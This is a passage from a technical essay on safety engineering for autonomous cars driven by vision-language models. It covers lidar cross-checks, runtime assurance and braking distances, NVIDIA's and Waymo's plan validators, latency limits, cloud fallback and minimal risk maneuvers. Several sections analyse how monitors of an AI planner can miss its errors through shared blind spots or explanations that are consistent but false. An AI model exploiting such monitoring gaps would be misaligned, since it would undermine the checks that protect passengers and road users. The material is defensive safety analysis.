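The overlap test has the same dependence. If its list of solid objects comes from the VLM that missed the barrier, the trajectory passes the test. The list therefore needs a separate source, and lidar is a good one because it measures distance directly. It can register a surface 60 meters ahead without any model recognizing it as a barrier. Waymo combines lidar with radar, which can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust, and with cameras, which capture signs and colors.

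The car also needs a rule for when its inputs disagree. Waymo also uses detailed maps, but a map made before the crew arrived would show an open lane. In the example, the VLM and the map would then both indicate a clear lane and only the lidar an obstacle, so a majority vote would send the car into the barrier. For solid obstacles, one reliable sensor has to be able to overrule the rest, even though this makes false alarms more likely.

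Many cars have fewer sensors to compare. The Mercedes that Se rode in relies mainly on cameras, with radar and ultrasonic sensors but no lidar. NVIDIA's planned design for driverless cars has 14 cameras, nine radars and one lidar.

Some planners also give a written reason for each trajectory, so a monitor can check that the two match. Yu and colleagues tested such a monitor on Alpamayo 1.5. It could catch a planner that writes "stop for the barrier" and then outputs a path at constant speed, but not the error in the roadworks example, because "the lane is clear, keep going" matches a trajectory that keeps going. NVIDIA trains Alpamayo to make its reasons and actions agree, and reports a 37% improvement in consistency for the first model, but this training does not by itself make the reasons true.

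A change in the explanation may be a more useful signal than a mismatch. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared Alpamayo's outputs for clean and disturbed images in 15,968 cases across the eight disturbances. The explanation changed in 34% of cases, and in those the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far as in the rest. The deviation was as large when one word changed as when the whole explanation did. The type of action stayed the same in 71% of the changed explanations, so a monitor that checked only for a new type of action would have missed most of the changes.

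A car on the road has no clean image to compare with the live one. Engineers could add noise to the live image and run the model again, but this takes more computing, and the study did not test it as a way to detect hallucinations. The comparison would also miss the error if the model overlooked the barrier in both images and gave the same explanation twice.

### Runtime assurance and the last safe moment

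When a check rejects a trajectory, another controller has to take over. In runtime assurance, a complex controller drives most of the time while a monitor checks it and a simple controller stands by. The simple controller might only be able to brake in the car's lane. Because it does so little, engineers can verify that it will keep the car safe if it starts from any of a known set of states.

The monitor repeats the same test many times a second. It predicts the state the car will be in at the next test if the complex controller keeps driving. If the simple controller could still keep the car safe from that state, the complex controller stays in control. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately, while a safe maneuver still exists.

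For a stationary barrier, the condition is easy to write down. Let *d* be the distance to the barrier, *v* the car's speed, *a* its deceleration, and *τ* the total delay for detecting the problem, switching controllers and applying the brakes. The car can stop in time only if

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of half a second, the latest moments for switching are:

| Speed | Deceleration | Distance needed | Time to impact at constant speed |
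|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 31 m | 2.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 19 m | 1.4 s |
| 120 km/h | 4 m/s² | 156 m | 4.7 s |
| 120 km/h | 8 m/s² | 86 m | 2.6 s |

If the lidar first registers the barrier at 60 meters, a car at 50 km/h can stop gently with 29 meters to spare. A car at 120 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² still hits the barrier at about 74 km/h. Its simple controller could work as designed and still not prevent the crash, because the car switched to it too late to stop safely.

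The monitor must therefore check far enough ahead to leave time for braking. Marques and colleagues counted a plan as unsafe if it would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. At 120 km/h, a monitor using that definition would trigger too late even for hard braking. Alpamayo's trajectories cover 6.4 seconds, which is enough at both speeds if the sensors can detect obstacles at that distance. Waiting for repeated flags before acting reduces the time margin.

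Other traffic can also make a fallback maneuver unsafe. If a truck is following closely, braking at 8 m/s² may cause a rear-end collision, so the monitor has to switch early enough for gentler braking to work. If engineers have verified the simple controller only for braking in the lane, the monitor cannot treat moving into an open left lane as a fallback.

Verification covers how the simple controller handles its inputs, but not whether those inputs are correct. If no sensor detects a barrier, the monitor will keep classifying the car as safe until it hits the barrier.

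### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA has described a design close to runtime assurance. TechInformed (2026) reports that chief executive Jensen Huang presented it at CES in January. The design runs two driving systems in parallel, Alpamayo and a more traditional, rules-based one. Huang said that in a situation he is "not very confident in", a "policy and safety evaluator" switches back to the rules-based system. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists the evaluator among the parts Huang named.

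NVIDIA's written material describes an end-to-end AI stack that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. In an interview with S&P Global, NVIDIA presents them as two diverse algorithms working together.

The low-confidence trigger that Huang described would not fire in the roadworks example, but the full design seems broader. A diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025) ends with either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan, and its labels include "Safety Guardrails" as well as "Anomalies and Uncertainty". In June 2026, NVIDIA described its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions and included automatic emergency braking in the same safety layer. Emergency braking does not require the planner to be unsure, so it could respond if its own sensors detected the barrier.

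None of these accounts gives the evaluator's switching rule, the share of bad plans it misses or how often it interrupts good ones. They also don't specify whether the two stacks use the same cameras and perception software. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on Alpamayo "independent" but does not describe them. In its longer safety report, NVIDIA recommends combining generative models with uncertainty estimates and guardrails, and says it is still exploring learned models for judging the risk of perception failures.

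It is also unclear which cars run Alpamayo. At CES, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first passenger car to feature it. In August, the company still did not expect the first production cars with distilled versions until around the end of the year. Test results for the published models therefore do not show how the CLA's software performs. The CLA is also a Level 2 car, which its driver must supervise, so its road record would not show whether the evaluator is good enough for a driverless car.

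### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo already runs its check in driverless cars. Waymo says its onboard validation layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposed trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. That description doesn't mention the VLM's confidence, so the layer could reject a path through the barrier even if the VLM had reported a clear lane.

Waymo's validation layer uses AI, including reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". In classical runtime assurance, by contrast, engineers trust the backup because it is simple. A learned checker may recognize dangers that are hard to write as rules, such as a cyclist who is about to swerve, but it is harder to verify. Part of the check may still be conventional, since Waymo says its main model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which the car can use to validate its plans while driving.

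Waymo does not give the layer's error rates in either account or explain what the car does after a rejection. The car might follow the planner's next-best trajectory, slow down or begin an MRM. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole is safe, but it does not show how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

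### Shared blind spots and needless braking

In all these designs, the checker may fail in the same scenes as the planner. Waymo says its foundation model generates both the trajectories and the "signals for trajectory validation". The company also adapts this model to run its simulator and its Critic, an AI system that looks for bad driving. If the model represents some type of barrier badly, the planned path could be wrong, and the validation signals, simulated tests and Critic's review could all fail to reveal it. The validation layer may have other inputs that prevent this, but Waymo has not described any.

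A checker is much less useful if it tends to miss the same obstacles as the planner. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the checker misses one in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 encounters. If the checker misses half of the obstacles that the planner misses, this happens once in 2,000 encounters, or 50 times as often. The checker's overall miss rate could be 1% in both cases, so engineers would not find the problem by testing the checker alone. They need to test it on obstacles that the planner has missed.

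The objection is strongest when the checker is a second neural network that uses the same cameras. Low sun can spoil the image for both networks, and if they learned from the same labeled data, they may make the same mistakes. The objection is much weaker for an overlap test based on lidar, which does not depend on daylight or on recognizing the object. Lidar has its own weaknesses, but they are less likely to coincide with the VLM's.

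Another objection is that checkers make a car too cautious. If any one sensor can stop the car, each sensor's false alarms add to the number of needless stops. Two sensors that each report a false obstacle once in 100 hours would cause a needless stop about every 50 hours. On her ride through San Francisco, Se noticed the car sometimes brake for no visible reason, hesitate briefly and defer too much to other drivers. She attributes this to the car's limited sensors and computing power, so her account is not evidence that the safety stack caused it.

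The car can make false alarms less disruptive by checking the obstacle again before it has to brake. At 50 km/h, with an apparent obstacle 60 meters ahead, it has about two seconds before it must start braking at 4 m/s². It can ease off during that time and take more lidar readings, then speed up again if the obstacle turns out to be spray or a plastic bag. At 120 km/h, it has no time to check because 60 meters is already too short for a full stop. On fast roads, designers must either make the checker detect obstacles from much further away or accept more false alarms.

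The planner could also propose another trajectory before the car switches to a fallback maneuver. This may work if the first path clipped the edge of the barrier. It is less likely to work if the planner's input describes the whole lane as clear, since every new path may also run through the barrier.

Errors about what a scene means are harder to catch than errors about where objects are. If the planner misreads a police officer's gesture, its path may still pass every geometric and traffic-rule test. Lidar can measure the position of the officer's arm but cannot interpret the gesture. A second vision-language model could interpret it, but may have learned from similar images and make the same mistake.

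## What to do when the model is late or unreachable

A car that cannot interpret an officer's gesture could send its camera images to a larger model in a data center. The reply might take several seconds, and if the connection drops, it won't come at all. The car can detect both problems with a timer, so engineers can decide in advance how it should respond to each.

### Heartbeats, deadlines and stale answers

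A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. If a remote server sends one every 100 milliseconds, and the car treats the connection as lost after three in a row are missing, the car detects the loss in less than half a second. But a server can keep sending heartbeats while a request waits in a queue, so each request also needs its own deadline, after which the car acts without the answer.

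An answer can also be stale, describing a scene that has since changed. To detect this, the car attaches the time of the camera image to each request, and the model returns that time with its answer. If the limit is two seconds and the image is 2.6 seconds old, the car discards the answer. Without this check, the car might obey an officer's "go" signal after the officer has changed it to "stop".

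The default action is what the car does when the deadline passes without an answer from the model. It must still be possible at that moment, so engineers have to choose it before the car sends the request. If the model only advises, the default can be the onboard planner's cautious plan. If the model outputs the trajectory, the default might be to follow the last trajectory briefly and then brake.

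Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, used such rules on a full-size electric van. They accepted a driving model only if 95% of its plans were ready within 1.2 seconds of the camera image. In their faster tests, with a speed limit of 14 km/h, each plan covered four seconds. When a plan ran out, the controller held its last command, and it stopped the van if no new plan arrived within another 1.5 seconds. The van could travel 22 meters in those 5.5 seconds. A car at 130 km/h would travel 199 meters, so engineers cannot reuse a slow vehicle's time limit on a fast one.

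While waiting for a new plan, a controller can hold the last speed and steering command, or it can keep following the last planned path and correct for the car's current position. Huang and colleagues tested held commands in simulation with SimLingo, a driving VLA that needs more than half a second per plan. With a half-second deadline, the car collided on 80% to 90% of routes. In another test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but let the model keep replanning from the car's current speed and position. The collision rate stayed near normal. The comparison somewhat favors the frozen images, because the freezes came in random bursts while SimLingo was routinely late.

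The two methods did not clearly differ on the van. The safety driver took over three times in 6.1 minutes of path following and four times in 7.4 minutes of held commands. A rater who did not know which method was running blamed a stale command for only one of the seven takeovers.

Following an old path also works only for a limited time. Huang and colleagues tested delays on a van driven by LTF, a driving network that contains no language model. When they delayed each plan by an extra second, the plans were typically 2.3 seconds old, and the van completed all three trips. With two extra seconds, the plans were typically 3.9 seconds old, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

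### How late current models are

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes answers in under 50 milliseconds as an unmet requirement for safety-critical use. *AutoMoT* (2026) reports responding in 37 milliseconds by updating its reasoning less often than its actions and reusing the latest reasoning in between. Updating both together takes 117 milliseconds. Because the faster version acts on older reasoning, the reasoning needs its own age limit.

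Writing text can take much longer than planning a motion. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a VLA that outputs a trajectory in under 100 milliseconds on a data-center processor but needs about 4.5 seconds to write a 166-token explanation. Its developers turn off the explanation when speed matters. Processing images also takes time. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a system that needs about 540 milliseconds even with small language models, and 400 of those go to processing the camera images.

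Alpamayo 1.5 writes only about 16 tokens of reasoning per plan. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, found that this took 272 of the 717 milliseconds it needed on a workstation processor. They cut the total to 151 milliseconds in four main ways:

- The model reuses its work on earlier video frames.
- A small second model drafts several tokens at once for the main model to check.
- The software skips some of the steps that refine the trajectory.
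- It stores the language model's weights at lower precision.

In 100 simulated clips, the faster version had a lower collision rate than the original (15% versus 19%) but a higher wrong-lane rate (51% versus 45%), so it was not clearly less safe.

NVIDIA's figure of 99 milliseconds for an earlier Alpamayo model comes from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Li and colleagues measured 704 milliseconds for the public version on a similar workstation processor. Different software or a different model version might explain the gap. The table includes Li and colleagues' results for Jetson Thor, a compact NVIDIA computer closer to what a vehicle could carry.

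| Model and computer | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT, reusing earlier reasoning | 37 ms | 0.5 m | 1.3 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive, workstation | 151 ms | 2.1 m | 5.5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, workstation | 717 ms | 10 m | 26 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive, Jetson Thor | 944 ms | 13 m | 34 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 in the van, from image to plan | 1.97 s | 27 m | 71 m |
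| Alpamayo 1.5, Jetson Thor | 3.77 s | 52 m | 136 m |

All these figures are for one trajectory. An uncertainty score that compares several trajectories takes longer. On Jetson Thor, generating six trajectories took 14.6 seconds, or 1.5 seconds with FlashDrive.

Most of the published figures also leave out the time before and after the model runs. In the van, LTF computed a plan in about 0.06 seconds, but the slowest 5% of its plans were ready more than 0.81 seconds after the camera image, mainly because the software waited for a side camera. DriveVA, the candidate with the highest benchmark score, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan and 1.50 seconds from image to finished plan. While the controller was following a plan, the image used to make it was typically 2.26 seconds old. A deadline that starts when the model begins computing would not count much of this delay.

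Other software running on the same computer can also slow the planner. Alpamayo 1.5's median computing time was 1.3 seconds when it ran alone in the van and 4.5 seconds when the van's display tools and other standard programs were also running. One plan in 20 then took longer than 7.5 seconds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that a vehicle needs bounded delay and predictable memory use as well as an accurate model. The van's results support this, since a low average delay helps little if the slow plans come in the most unusual scenes.

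### Which decisions can wait

Suppose a slow model takes 5.7 seconds to answer a car's question, which is within the range that Alpamayo showed on the busy computer. If the answer is "stop", the car needs the distance it covers while waiting plus its braking distance. The table assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s² after the answer arrives. The last column shows the total if the car also slows at 2 m/s² while waiting.

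| Speed | Distance while waiting | Braking distance | Total | Total if it slows while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 79 m | 24 m | 103 m | 47 m |
| 130 km/h | 206 m | 163 m | 369 m | 250 m |

The stopping condition for the concrete barrier also gives the longest time that a car can wait. For a hazard at distance *D*, with speed *v* and deceleration *a*, it is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

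If a truck is burning 300 meters ahead on a motorway, a car traveling at 130 km/h can wait 3.8 seconds for the model's answer before it must brake, so an answer that takes 5.7 seconds comes too late. If the car starts slowing as soon as it sends the question, it will be traveling at 89 km/h when the answer arrives and can still stop with 50 meters to spare. Drivers behind may not expect it to slow that much, so this can be risky even when the truck turns out to be harmless.

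A slow or remote model can help with decisions that are still several hundred meters away, such as which lane to take through roadworks or whether to leave at the next exit. It can also help a car that has already stopped, for example in front of a police officer, because the car covers no distance during the 5.7 seconds, though the traffic behind it has to wait too. Onboard software that answers within a fraction of a second has to handle braking for a pedestrian or steering around debris.

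### AESOP and the use of waiting time

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach of slowing the vehicle and keeping several escape routes open while waiting for a language model's answer. Its system, AESOP, has a fast detector that flags unusual scenes, a slow language model that chooses a response, and a controller that manages the vehicle's motion until the answer comes.

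**The fast detector** compares the current scene with scenes from normal operation. Object-recognition software lists what the camera shows, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding, a row of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. With *e* as the current embedding and *eᵢ* as the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

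The fraction is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is low if the vehicle has seen something similar before. In the main tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for normal scenes, so about 5% of normal scenes raise an alarm. AESOP runs about ten times a second, so alarms would come every two seconds on average, though they would be clustered.

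They also tested the detector on simulated driving scenes, some of which contained a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. With the small model MPNet, which takes 0.03 seconds on an onboard computer, the detector caught 69% of the unusual scenes. With Mistral, a larger model that takes 0.32 seconds, it caught 95%. Both versions raised false alarms in 5% of normal scenes.

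Those results depend on a correct list of objects. With the lists the recognition software produced, accuracy was 70% at best, partly because the software was trained on real photographs and the scenes were computer-generated. False alarms were also less common on familiar roads. When the researchers removed normal images of the affected routes from the stored set, the false alarm rate rose to 19% with Mistral, and from 5% to 57% with a version that compared images directly. A car in a new part of town might therefore keep slowing down for ordinary streets.

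**The slow reasoner** starts when the detector raises an alarm. It receives a description of the scene and a list of recovery options, and answers with either "continue" or one of the options. In a text-only test about air taxis, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a recovery in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. When it had to answer immediately, it called for a recovery in only 65% of the dangerous cases.

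**The controller** repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, a method called model predictive control. AESOP plans one normal trajectory and one recovery trajectory for each option. It imposes three conditions on them:

$$u^{i}_{t} = u^{0}_{t}, \qquad u^{i}_{t:t+K} = u^{j}_{t:t+K}, \qquad x^{i}_{t+T+1} \in \mathcal{X}^{i}_{R}$$

Here *u* is the control input, such as acceleration, and *x* is the vehicle's state. Trajectory 0 is the normal plan, and *i* and *j* are any two recovery plans. The first condition makes every recovery plan start with the same step as the normal plan. The second makes all recovery plans identical for *K* steps, the longest time the language model should need. The third requires each recovery plan to reach its recovery region, a set of states in which the vehicle can safely remain, by the end of the planning period *T*.

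On a motorway, the options might be to stop on the hard shoulder or to take the next exit. Both plans could begin by slowing down in the lane nearest the shoulder. After an alarm, the car would do this first and turn toward the shoulder or the exit only when the model's answer arrived. If the answer was "continue", the car would speed up again.

Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two simpler controllers in 500 simulated flights of a four-rotor drone. A dangerous anomaly appeared one to four seconds into each flight, and the language model could take up to 1.5 seconds to choose a landing zone. The drone reached the chosen zone in 100% of flights with AESOP, 23% with an earlier method called fallback-safe control and 15% with a naive controller.

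The naive controller planned only a route to the drone's destination and searched for a recovery route after the model's answer arrived. By then the drone often could not reach the chosen zone. Fallback-safe control always kept some recovery routes available, but it did not account for the delay and continued normal flight while waiting for the model. In one flight, grassy areas were within reach when the detector triggered. By the time the model chose one of them, the drone had flown on and its available routes led to other zones, so it crash-landed.

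AESOP's design guarantees its 100% success rate if the answer arrives within *K* steps and the vehicle moves as the controller predicts, and the simulation met both conditions. The result therefore shows how much difference planning for the delay makes, but not whether the model chose the right landing zone, because a flight counted as successful whenever the drone reached the zone the model had picked.

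On a real drone, the answers came from GPT-3.5 over a network. Sinha and colleagues timed 500 requests, which took 3.1 seconds on average, and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile. About one answer in 20 would miss that limit, although none did in the flights. They left the question of how to handle a late answer for future work. A designer could add a default option, since every recovery trajectory is still available when the *K* steps end. On the motorway, the car could then stop on the shoulder.

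### On board, in the cloud or both

An onboard model keeps working when the network fails, but it has to fit the car's memory, power supply and budget. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) argues that the newest driving models are outgrowing what car processors can economically run. A cloud model avoids these limits but depends on a connection whose speed varies. The paper adds that most research leaves open how to divide the work between car and cloud.

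*Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a small onboard VLM with a cloud model. The onboard VLM supplies information to a cautious local driving policy, and the car consults the cloud model only when the traffic situation justifies it. This version and one that consulted the cloud at regular intervals both completed all 40 test tasks, but the risk-adaptive version sent 54% fewer requests and took longer to change lanes. With only 40 tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the result is stronger evidence of saved requests than of safety.

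The kind of answer the cloud sends also matters, because general information about the task goes out of date more slowly than a detailed plan. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a robot whose cloud model sends this general information, while a local model decides each movement from live camera images. The paper claims robustness only for the delays it tested, and says the robot would still need time stamps and a local fallback for long disconnections.

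For a car, the combined design is the most convincing, provided that the onboard software can always complete a default action alone. The cloud model can then suggest a lane or a detour, and if its output is lost, the trip may be slower or less comfortable, but the onboard software still controls the car. A cloud model that outputs the trajectory itself is much harder to justify because, even if it were as fast as an onboard model, every gap in coverage would leave the car with an increasingly outdated plan.

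### When a remote driver loses the connection

Some companies use remote drivers to get vehicles through places that their ADS cannot handle. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe the problem that arises if the connection fails while a remote driver is steering a car through roadworks outside its ODD. The ADS then has to perform an MRM in a place it was not designed for.

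A better network makes delays and lost connections less likely but cannot prevent them all, because the connection depends on radio masts and how many people are using them, and the carmaker controls neither. Even two separate networks cannot guarantee a connection, and a single large outage can cut off many vehicles at once.

Braking in a straight line is the obvious fallback because it requires no understanding of the scene, but some of the same researchers found in earlier simulations that a rear-end collision is highly probable when another car is following, even when the vehicle brakes only as hard as an ordinary driver would. A British guide to remote operation, cited by Brettin and colleagues, also says a straight-line stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. It says the vehicle needs enough onboard automation to perform a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) when the link fails.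 Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving also requires an MRM function but does not specify its design in detail.

Brettin and colleagues propose to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) without the remote connection. In their example, the automated driving system can drive on a motorway only in dry weather, but a separate onboard system can bring the vehicle to an MRC in rain, so a remote driver may continue the trip when it starts to rain. No onboard system in the example can reach an MRC in snow, so remote driving in snow is not allowed, however good the connection. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer but not in winter.

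The proposal is an argument that has not been tested on roads. The researchers acknowledge its main weakness. A system that can always reach an MRC without a human is in effect a Level 4 system, and companies often use remote driving to avoid building one. But stopping safely in the rain is a narrower task than completing a whole trip in it, so the extra system may still be easier to build than a full ADS for the same conditions.

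The same limit makes sense for a cloud model. A car that needs the model to find its way through roadworks should enter only if its onboard software could bring it to an acceptable stop at any point along the way. If the only route is a single narrow lane with nowhere to pull over, the car should get the model's answer before it enters.

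## Choosing a maneuver to fit the cause

A car may already be in the narrow lane when the model's answer fails to arrive. It then needs a maneuver that suits both its location and the cause of the problem, but no standard specifies which one to use. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), classifies minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) but leaves out the decision to start one, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the causes. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 causes, including lost radio links, roadworks with special signs and incorrect road markings, but not a planner that works as designed and is unsure what it is looking at. Designers therefore have to work out what each maneuver needs and what still works under each kind of problem.

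### What each maneuver needs

The table runs roughly from the mildest maneuver to the most drastic. The needs combine published definitions with engineering judgment.

| Maneuver | What the car must sense | Map and position | Steering | ISO 23793-1 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep going | Road and traffic on all sides | As in normal driving | Yes | None |
| Follow a conventional planner | Objects and lanes, without relying on the language model | Often a detailed map | Yes | None, unless it ends in an MRM |
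| Straight stop | Obstacles ahead | Not needed | No | Type 1 |
| In-lane stop | Obstacles ahead and lane edges | Can replace missing markings | Within the lane | Type 2 |
| Shoulder stop | Traffic on all sides and free space on the shoulder | Where the shoulder begins and ends | Across lanes | Type 3, in draft |
| Leave the road and park | Traffic on all sides, for longer | Exits and parking places | Yes | None for leaving the road |
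| Brake hard | The obstacle ahead | Not needed | Optional | None; collision avoidance |

The numbering of the maneuver types has changed. BSI's *ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems* records the original proposal, which had five types, including stops in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane. The published standard groups the maneuvers into traffic-lane stops and shoulder stops, and sets requirements only for types 1 and 2. A second part, which ISO also titles *Intelligent transport systems*, will cover the shoulder stop, but Kröger and Brettin still described it as a draft in August 2026.

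Continuing at a lower speed has some support in standards, even though it is not an MRM. ISO's (2023) specification for motorway chauffeur systems, a kind of Level 3 system, includes clauses on continuing after an adverse event and on "performance-impaired operation". *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, also accepts that a vehicle with some kinds of failure may finish its trip at a lower speed or only on certain roads.

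A conventional planner, such as the rules-based stack in NVIDIA's design, helps only if its object and lane data don't come from the model in doubt. ISO treats the minimal risk maneuver as a function within the automated driving system (ADS), while Brettin and colleagues want a dedicated system for it. A dedicated system protects better if a problem affects the whole ADS, but it adds hardware and software that can fail.

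A straight stop uses the brakes but not the steering, so it suits a car that can no longer locate its lane. It works badly at high speed. If a car enters a bend with a radius of one kilometer with its wheels pointing straight ahead, and brakes at 4 m/s² from 120 km/h, it will stop almost 10 meters off its line, compared with 0.3 meters from 50 km/h. An in-lane stop avoids this by following the lane, but the car must be able to locate the lane edges. Where no markings are visible, ISO accepts other evidence of the edge, such as crash barriers or the car's position on a digital map.

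UN Regulation 157, the rules for automated lane keeping, gives the most detailed conditions for reaching a shoulder. It allows a lane change during an MRM only if the change is expected to minimize risk. The car needs sensors covering the front, sides and rear, no failure may limit its ability to change lanes safely, and enough space must be free or about to become free. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, it may stop on the lane marking. A system that cannot change lanes during an MRM may not operate above 60 km/h. The drafters evidently considered an in-lane stop adequate as the only option in slow traffic but not on a fast motorway.

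Leaving the road is the most demanding maneuver for a damaged system. According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, parking outside a driving lane requires steering, braking, propulsion and the ability to detect and respond to objects. A car traveling at 80 km/h would need all of them for nearly four more minutes to reach an exit five kilometers away.

Under ISO's standard, hard braking is separate from the minimal risk maneuver (MRM). An MRM is meant to stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is seldom the quickest. Collision avoidance runs in parallel, so the car can brake hard for a pedestrian during any of the other maneuvers.

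### The case for several stopping places

In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions (MRCs) because a system can degrade in many ways while driving. If engineers accepted only the hard shoulder as an MRC, a car with a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic could not reach it. Accepting any stop in the lane would allow a car in good mechanical order to halt in traffic beside an empty shoulder.

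The essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) suggests that such a hierarchy could run from stopping in place to stopping in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a parking lot and finally in front of a hospital emergency department. It also proposes that the car should at least stop outside active lanes, unless the road or a part of the vehicle other than the ADS prevents it.

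A better stopping place is worth reaching only if the way there is safe enough. At the invented costs used earlier to set thresholds, stopping in a motorway lane costs 5,000 units, stopping on the shoulder 500 and a collision 100,000. If moving to the shoulder carries a collision risk *r*, the shoulder is better while

$$500 + 100{,}000\,r < 5{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad r < 4.5\%$$

Suppose a damaged rear radar raises the risk to 2% for each lane change. If the car is in the lane beside the shoulder, moving to the shoulder carries a total penalty of 2,500 units and is worthwhile. If the car is two lanes further over, it needs three lane changes and the penalty rises to about 6,400, so it is better to stop where it is.

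According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues also hold that whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often the vehicle performs MRMs and how readily someone can resolve the stop, as well as on how risky the position is. In an invented example, one design stops in the lane once in 10,000 hours and somebody clears it in ten minutes. Another stops on the shoulder once in 100 hours and waits an hour each time. Even if a minute in the lane is ten times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder, the shoulder design accumulates 60 times as much risk. The frequency of stops matters for a language-model planner because its false alarms could trigger far more of them than broken parts do.

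The ranking also depends on the type of road. Kröger and Brettin consider an in-lane stop usually unsafe on a motorway, but less critical on an urban or rural road, where speed differences are smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) observes that the MRC concept assumes less motion means less risk. A hierarchy relaxes that assumption by allowing a car to drive another 500 meters to reach a lay-by.

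Each extra stopping place adds maneuvers to verify and changes between them to test, so a small, thoroughly tested hierarchy may be safer than a long one. For a motorway car, choosing reliably between stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder matters much more than distinguishing finely between ten kinds of parking place.

### Matching the cause to the maneuver

The last column separates what rests on a standard or rule, on an experiment, or on engineering judgment.

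| Cause | Road | What the car can still trust | Maneuver | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about meaning | City street | Positions of objects, lanes, onboard planner | Slow down and look again; wait at the roadside if doubt remains | Judgment |
| Unsure about meaning | Motorway | The same | Slow slightly, keep the lane and choose an action that suits every likely reading | Judgment |
| Unsure about geometry | City street | Measured distances ahead | Slow until the car can stop within the road it can confirm is clear, then stop in lane if necessary | Judgment |
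| Unsure about geometry | Motorway | Measured distances, perhaps lane edges from another source | Conventional planner if it can locate the lane; otherwise an in-lane or straight stop | Judgment; UN rule against an unsafe lane change |
| Failed check: obstacle in the path | Any | The sensor that found the obstacle, the brakes | Brake in lane, then use a conventional planner or the shoulder | Experiment for braking; UN rule for reaching the shoulder |
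| No answer from a model that advises | Any | The whole onboard system | Continue without the advice; slow if a decision depends on it | Judgment, with some support from experiment |
| No answer from a model that outputs the trajectory | City street | The last path, for a few seconds | Follow the path while braking and stop in lane | Experiment at low speed |
| No answer from a model that outputs the trajectory | Motorway | The last path and any conventional planner | Conventional planner drives to the shoulder; without one, stop in lane | EU rule |

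When the planner is unsure what a sign or gesture means, the car can usually still measure where everything is. Slowing down gives the planner more time and a closer view. ISO's standard supports this choice indirectly, because it counts temporary stops inside the operational design domain (ODD) as part of normal driving. A large drop in speed is more dangerous on a motorway than in a city, so there the car should slow less and choose an action that is acceptable under either reading. For example, if a blurred sign may announce a closed left lane, moving to the right lane early has little downside.

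Doubt about geometry is more serious because it affects the car's own path. In a city, the car can compensate by slowing down. With a delay of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², it can safely drive at up to 43 km/h if it can confirm 30 meters of clear road, or 23 km/h if it can confirm 10 meters. On a motorway, a planner that cannot locate the lane edge probably cannot locate the shoulder either, which rules out a lane change. A conventional planner may still find the lane from a map and lidar. If it cannot, the car can only stop in or near its lane.

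A failed check gives the car a specific object to respond to, at a measured distance. The best evidence for braking at once comes from simulator tests by Xiong and colleagues, but all their scenarios were dangerous, so the results support braking for a confirmed obstacle more than braking for every alarm. If the check fails only because the path would break a traffic rule, the planner can propose another path, and the car may not need a fallback maneuver.

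If an advisory model stops responding, the car doesn't need to slow down unless a decision depends on the model's answer. In that case, AESOP's simulated drone flights support keeping several maneuvers available while the car waits.

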